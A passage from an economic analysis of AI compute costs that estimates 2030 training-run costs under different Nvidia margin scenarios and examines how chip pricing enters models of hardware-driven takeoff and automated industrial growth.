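Nesov's forecast uses prices and keeps margins fixed. One reader expected Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. To get 60%, he assumed that margin makes up 90% of the server's price, which is about $34,000 of the $49,000 per chip that an H100 cluster costs. That margin is too high for a whole server because it contains other companies' parts. If a third of the total cost is avoidable, as the upper estimate for Blackwell data centres suggests, the saving is 1.2 years.

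He also pointed out that a quick fall in margins would make the slowdown look sharper. If the resulting price cut comes before 2029, it adds to growth in years when growth is already rapid, and can't add to growth in the 2030s.

Another reader, whose growth factors match Dean's, suggested forecasting from chip production instead, because a forecast from budgets depends on profit margins. He expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year after the slowdown and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold growth in compute and shortens the 22 years to 17. He concluded that collapsing margins, which he first thought might explain the difference from Nesov's 1.4, could not do so, because a one-time fall can't explain a gap in growth rates that lasts for decades. The two forecasts are close once growth in spending is included, since Nesov allowed spending to keep growing by about 10% a year, and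 1.1 × 1.4 is about 1.54.

A harder objection to answer is that if total spending on chips stops growing, spending on chip research may stop growing too, and the 1.4 could then fall. Nesov treats the 1.4 as a starting point for adjustments, since the trend has continued through several changes in what drove it. The objection is stronger for a fall in margins, because margins pay for the research. Based on the quarterly accounts quoted earlier, Nvidia needs a gross margin of about 24% to cover its present operating expenses at its present volume. Below that, it would have to sell more chips, find other money or cut research. If it cut research, a forecast that assumed cheaper chips and an unchanged trend could be wrong about the trend.

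### A run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times as large as the run priced earlier. It would also be twice what Nesov's $140 billion system could manage in 2028, assuming, as he does, 40% utilisation for three and a half months. At 2026 prices, the system would cost the following.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP ÷ 9.2 million seconds | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| ÷ 40% utilisation | 2.7 × 10²² FLOP/s of peak speed |
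| ÷ 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GB200 | 10.9 million chips |
| × $80,000 per chip, with server, network and building | $870 billion |

Four years of progress at 1.4-fold a year divide this cost by 3.84, to about $230 billion. The right rate here is 1.4 because Nesov measured it on whole systems. Epoch's 49% covers only chips, and buildings and power equipment don't improve that fast.

For the other cases, suppose 44% of the money goes to Nvidia at a 75% margin, as in a $50 billion data centre with $22 billion of Nvidia products.

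If competition cuts Nvidia's margin to 50% by 2030, its part of the bill halves and the total falls by 22%, to about $180 billion. If the margin disappears, the total falls by a third, to $150 billion. Dividing the whole bill by four would give $57 billion, which is too low because only Nvidia's part of the bill would shrink. Nvidia's share of the bill is growing, though. If it grows enough that removing the margin halves the cost of a data centre, the system would cost about $115 billion without the margin.

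In a scenario of continued scarcity, buyers of Nvidia's products get only 6% more for their money each year, as they did in 2023 and early 2024, while everything else follows the trend. The total is $300 billion if this lasts two years and two normal years follow, or $430 billion if it lasts all four.

| Case | Nvidia's margin in 2030 | Cost of the system | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, and the margin disappears | 0% | $150 billion | $10 billion |
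| Trend, and the margin shrinks | 50% | $180 billion | $12 billion |
| Trend only | 75% | $230 billion | $15 billion |
| Trend, with two years of scarcity | 86% | $300 billion | $20 billion |
| Trend, with four years of scarcity | 92% | $430 billion | $29 billion |

The owner's yearly costs, including electricity, are about 23 cents per dollar invested. The last column charges the run for three and a half months of these costs, on the assumption that the system has other useful work for the rest of its life.

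The highest cost is 2.8 times the lowest, a gap equal to about three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Neither extreme is likely. Nvidia couldn't pay for research at a margin of zero, and a 92% margin would be higher than any estimated here for the H100, even at the height of its shortage. More expensive memory could keep prices that high with a lower margin, though. The two moderate cases, a 50% margin and two years of scarcity, give costs that differ by a factor of 1.7.

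Uncertainty about the slope has about the same effect. If growth is 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the trend-only system costs $305 billion instead of $230 billion, and at 1.5-fold it costs $170 billion. Utilisation affects the 2030 forecast more than either margins or the slope. Lowering it from the assumed 40% to 20%, which is about what Reflection achieved with Beam, raises the cost from $230 billion to $450 billion.

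The table assumes that developers own their hardware, but those that rent pay the market rate. If that rate in 2030 were four times the hourly cost, the ratio in SpaceX's reported deal with Google, the trend-only run would cost over $60 billion instead of $15 billion. That increase is larger than any the table shows from a change in Nvidia's margin.

Construction could also delay the run, even if a lower margin on chips made it cheaper. By Dean's figures for Rubin chips, the system would need about 15 gigawatts of power. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the estimates of how long such projects take don't depend on chip prices. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, was due about two years after construction began, and Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. A run in 2030 would need ten sites of Hyperion's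 size to be ready.

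## The floor in models of hardware-driven takeoff

The forecasts of training cost assume that people design and make the chips. If AI could do that work, better AI would lead to better or more plentiful chips, which would train and run still better AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. It is hardware-driven to the extent that AI causes it by speeding up chip design or production.

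A model of hardware-driven takeoff requires a starting value for how much compute a dollar buys, and most modellers take that value from market prices. Using manufacturing cost instead makes little difference to the speed of takeoff in most of the models, even though a B200 sells for more than five times what it costs to make.

### Three routes to more compute per dollar

| Route | What changes | How far it can go |
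|---|---|---|
| Lower margins | Sellers charge less for the same chip | Fourfold for a product with a 75% margin, about 1.3- to 1.5-fold for a whole data centre |
| Better chip technology | A chip that costs the same to make does more arithmetic | Until chips approach physical limits |
| Cheaper or larger production | The same chip costs less to make, or factories make more of them | Until energy, materials or sites run short |

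Technology and production can improve repeatedly, and each improvement can help bring about the next, whereas sellers can give up their margin only once. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, describes two loops of repeated improvement. In one, better AI automates more tasks, which speeds up hardware progress, makes compute cheaper and improves AI further. In the other, automation raises economic output, and investors put more money into AI. A fall in Nvidia's margin would speed up both loops, but only once.

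Larger production can add compute even if a dollar buys no more than before. It lowers prices mainly by ending shortages.

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar division. In the first type, AI improves only its own software. In the second, it also improves chip technology, and in the third, it expands chip production as well. Forethought's "The Industrial Explosion" (2025) extends the third type to factories and robots in general. None of these feedback loops depends on profit margins. Pricing compute at manufacturing cost would give each loop more compute to start with, but wouldn't make any of them self-sustaining.

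### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. He measures the distance between the two milestones in effective compute:

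effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as 20% automation, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple model where AI doesn't help with research, the effective compute of the largest training run grows fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold a year once that run uses a large share of the world's chips. Crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years. A fuller model, in which AI gradually takes over research and other work, gives five years with his best-guess inputs and a median of three years when he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

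In the fuller model, research spending raises FLOP per dollar, with diminishing returns and up to a limit. The formula above has no separate term for the seller's margin, so a modeller who switched from price to manufacturing cost would raise the initial FLOP per dollar.

If that made whole data centres 1.5 times cheaper, the gain would equal about four months of progress at the average pace of the eight-year version, or less than three months at the faster pace of the five-year version. Even a fourfold gain would equal only 14 months at the slower pace or nine months at the faster one, and it would require a data centre to consist entirely of Nvidia products.

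The gain also has to come during takeoff to shorten it. If competition removed Nvidia's margin before AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, takeoff would start and end sooner but last about as long. But margins seem more likely to rise than fall during takeoff, because chips would be more valuable than ever.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. In the model, hardware efficiency, *H*, is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and software efficiency, *S*, is the number of effective FLOP per actual FLOP. The cost of one effective FLOP per year is therefore 1 / (*H* × *S*).

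Epoch's benchmark for *H* is an H100 that costs $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar. At the H100's estimated manufacturing cost of $3,320, the figure would be nine times as high.

Hardware research then raises *H*:

growth rate of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × *R*^λ × Λ.

*R* is spending on hardware research, and θ, φ and λ determine how much progress that spending buys. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as *H* rises. Λ slows growth as *H* approaches its maximum:

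Λ = (log *H*max − log *H*) / (log *H*max − log *H*₀),

where *H*₀ is the starting value. Λ is 1 at the start and 0 at the maximum.

A modeller who entered a margin cut as an increase in *H* would therefore mistakenly slow later research in the model. Suppose the maximum is 1,000 times the starting value. A fourfold price cut would cover a fifth of that distance on a logarithmic scale, so Λ would fall to 0.8 and research would progress a fifth more slowly, even though the price cut had used up no ideas. A positive φ would slow it further. But physical limits apply to the operations a chip can perform per joule or per square millimetre, which don't depend on the seller's profit, so a lower margin also raises the maximum FLOP per dollar. It is safer to apply the research equation only to FLOP per dollar of manufacturing cost and to account for the margin separately.

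*GATE* deliberately leaves out profit margins. It assumes that a social planner, an imaginary authority that tries to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, makes all the investment decisions, so Epoch doesn't have to guess how competitive the market for compute will be. Nvidia's profit isn't a cost to the planner, because the money stays in the economy. The planner also pays for hardware research separately, so using a $30,000 chip price counts some of that research twice. Manufacturing cost, ideally without the suppliers' profits, would be more consistent with the model.

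Using manufacturing cost instead of chip price in Epoch's model would raise the starting amount of compute per dollar by much less than nine times, since large clusters also need networking, cooling and staff. Epoch also chooses the share of tasks already automated by AI at the start so that compute spending in the model matches actual spending. Redoing that step with cheaper chips would offset part of the change.

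The closest thing in *GATE* to a shortage is an adjustment cost, which makes compute more expensive the faster the economy adds it. If *x* is the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, then

average cost ÷ base cost = ((*a* × *x* + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × *a* × *x*).

The parameters *a* and χ determine how quickly costs rise, and Epoch considers values of χ above 2. With *a* = 1 and χ = 3, for example, an economy that adds twice its existing stock of compute in a year pays an average of 4.3 times the base cost for it. If the base cost falls to a quarter and the budget stays the same, the planner can add only 1.9 times as much compute as before, rather than four times as much, because faster expansion raises the average cost relative to the base cost.

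### How quickly a chip pays for itself

An AI company that earned back the cost of its chips quickly could keep buying more. The payback time is

cost of one more chip / yearly earnings after running costs.

A B200 rented all year at $6 an hour, towards the lower end of the prices published in November 2026, would bring in about $52,600. Electricity and other running costs would take roughly $2,000, leaving about $50,000.

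| What the investor pays for | Cost | Payback time | Earnings per year ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, server, network and building | $80,000 | 19 months | 0.6 |
| The same, with the chip at manufacturing cost | $51,400 | 12 months | 1.0 |
| Chip alone, at market price | $35,000 | 8 months | 1.4 |
| Chip alone, at manufacturing cost | $6,400 | 7 weeks | 7.8 |

The first two rows show that removing Nvidia's margin would shorten an investor's payback time by only about a third. In the last row, the number of chips would double every 32 days if owners reinvested all of their earnings and each new chip went to work immediately, but that row leaves out the cost of the server and building that a chip needs to earn anything.

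An AI company that buys from Nvidia has to pay the market price, so the payback time in the first row applies. For the economy as a whole, the $28,600 of gross profit on each chip is still available to invest, because Nvidia can spend it on research or pay in advance for its suppliers' new factories. If Nvidia spent all of it in these ways, compute could grow almost as fast as if the company sold its chips at cost. Growth would be slower if Nvidia returned the money to shareholders and they spent it on houses.

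### What delays do to growth

Chips that pay for themselves in weeks can't multiply in weeks if a factory takes years to build. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from a 2026 series of essays on growth in an automated economy, has a method for calculating the effect. Money committed before a factory or power plant opens earns nothing in the meantime, and the faster everything else is growing, the more that wait costs. The growth rate *g* has to satisfy

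*g* = (1 / payback time) × e^(−*g* × delay).

The next table applies this to the four paybacks, again with all earnings reinvested.

| Payback time | Doubling time with no delay | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months | 13 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 7 weeks | 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |

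A stock of the cheapest chips grows 12 times as fast as a stock of the most expensive installations if there is no delay, but only about three times as fast with a two-year delay. Removing Nvidia's margin from the price of a complete installation shortens the doubling time from 26 months to 20.

A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, according to research cited in *GATE*. The builder spends the money gradually, so the average dollar is spent about half that long before the factory is finished, and the one-year column is the right one for a factory considered alone. Other parts of the supply chain take longer. Dylan Patel says a large part of the $180 billion that Google is investing in 2026 is going into deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

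Both columns assume that enough money can always buy more capacity after a delay. If the number of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines grew by 20% a year however much customers offered, it would take 3.8 years to double, whatever the payback time. Huang, who is more optimistic, told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia has the supply chain for a trillion dollars of business over the next several years. That is about 25 gigawatts at the $40 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia expects from Vera Rubin. Such growth would be remarkable for any manufacturer, but it doesn't show that the supply chain could double its capacity every few months.

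The doubling times also assume that the thousandth new chip earns as much as the first. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises Davidson and two other researchers, Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on a similar assumption known as the AK model. In the usual economic formula, output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* stands for technology. If α is 0.4 and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by only 32%. The AK model sets α to 1, so output doubles whenever capital does.

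That would be a bad assumption about today's economy, but it becomes reasonable if machines can replace every worker, because capital and labour can then double together. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the economic theory and conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if humans still did the research. The criticism still applies if anything else stays fixed, such as the supply of lithography machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections to explosive growth and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It still advises against high confidence and leaves several questions open, including physical bottlenecks in production.

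### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast production could grow without human workers, using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work with 2017 production methods. If the economy put all its output into expanding capacity, it would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for better production methods and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

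*The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses market prices for chips. In its calculation, an eight-accelerator server costs $275,000, or $425,000 with networking, power and its share of the building. The paper assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Because people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server can then replace roughly 130 of them, and it pays for itself in about a week. This payback time implies that each worker's output is worth about $170,000 a year.

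Removing a 75% margin from the server would cut its price from $425,000 to about $220,000 and the payback time to half a week. The assumption about the brain's computation matters far more, since the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If AI needed 100 times as much computation, the server would take about two years to pay for itself.

In *Part 1*, growth barely slows if robot bodies cost more or AI workers need more compute. Even if both requirements were ten times as high, the economy would still double in just over two years. *Part 4* helps explain why. For each industry, it calculates how long the equipment must run to make as much of the industry's product as is needed, directly or through other industries, to replace that equipment.

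| Industry | Time to replace itself |
|---|---|
| Computing | 10 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Electric power, with today's fuels | 30 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days |
| Electric power, from solar panels | 19 months |

The whole economy takes about seven months to double with today's fuels and 17 months with solar power. It grows more slowly than any single industry's limit would allow because each industry also needs what the others make. Computing has the shortest doubling time in the table, so cheaper chips ease the least important constraint on growth.

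That conclusion depends on average figures for large industries, which may hide a bottleneck in the most advanced chips. One reader of Part 1 expected these chips to be the main limit on how fast an automated economy could grow. The essay's reply was that advanced chips are only a small share of the capital an economy needs, and that society can make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. The reader answered that everything depends on whether huge spending can speed up a complex industry with long lead times, and suggested that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

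The reply is convincing about money, since chip factories could cost several times as much without using up the economy's investment. It doesn't settle whether that money could buy the lithography machines in time, and the author admits that the data could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. Part 4 also concludes that chips and robots may limit growth more than energy or raw materials, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

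Another reader suggested making more chips with older processes, which need fewer of the scarcest machines. That would add compute, but at a higher cost per FLOP. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with an older process, has about a seventh of the B200's 16-bit speed, though some of the difference comes from the A100's older design and single die.

Today's economy also has to change what it makes before it can grow at these rates, because it produces too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again if people save half their income and new capital takes half a year to build. AI companies could grow faster than that for a while by taking electricity from other users, much as they have taken wafers from phones and computers.

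### What remains when labour is nearly free

If machines did all the work from the mine to the data centre, the cost of a chip would no longer include wages or a large part of what suppliers now charge for buildings and equipment. Energy, materials, machine time and scarce sites would still cost money.

Energy would matter most for chips in use. A one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion, or $80,000 per chip, holds about 475,000 B200s, so each uses around 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Over four years, each uses about 70,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $7,000 at 10 cents each, more than the chip costs to make. Even if B200s were free, a dollar of electricity would buy only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly what a dollar of manufacturing cost buys now.

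Better chips could lower that cost a great deal. Epoch puts the limit for ordinary silicon technology at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The B200 reaches about 10¹² at its peak 16-bit speed, so efficiency could improve by a factor of a few thousand. At the limit, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if chips cost nothing, reaching Ajeya Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar would require electricity at less than 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour or a different kind of chip.

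Electricity could become much cheaper too. Part 4 describes a solar power system made with as little material as possible and replaced after a year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, whereas today's silicon panels take about a year. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so they have little room to improve. Even if every material were made with the minimum energy, the system would need three days.

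Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so ores could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much. According to Part 4, building 1,000 terawatts of solar power, more than 50 times the world's present power use, would take twice the tin in known reserves.

The cost of machine time per accelerator depends on how fast the industry is growing. The chips for one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems occupy about $1.2 billion worth of lithography machines for a year, or $4,700 per accelerator. In an industry that grows slowly and uses each machine for ten years, the machines add about $470 to the cost of an accelerator. If the industry doubled its output every year, it would have to buy new machines long before recovering the cost of the old ones, and the added cost would rise to about $3,300 per accelerator. The cost of the rest of the factory would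 rise for the same reason. A manufacturing cost estimated from today's accounts is therefore too low for an explosive takeoff, unless automation makes the machines much cheaper.

Some jobs may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the workers freed from the other 19 could help. That works if the remaining task is easy to learn. But a lithography machine depends on specialists whose skills take years to acquire, and drivers and clerks couldn't replace them quickly.

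Cheap labour doesn't create more land or ore, and the owners of good sites could charge more as demand grew. These rents could keep the price of compute above the cost of energy, materials and machine time, even with many competing chipmakers. *GATE* includes an optional factor of production that investment can't increase, which represents this fixed supply.

In the first years of automation, prices would probably rise above the floor. Binder expects physical goods to cost more at first, because investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers before the new factories opened. Until supply caught up, an accelerator's price would again depend on the revenue it could generate.
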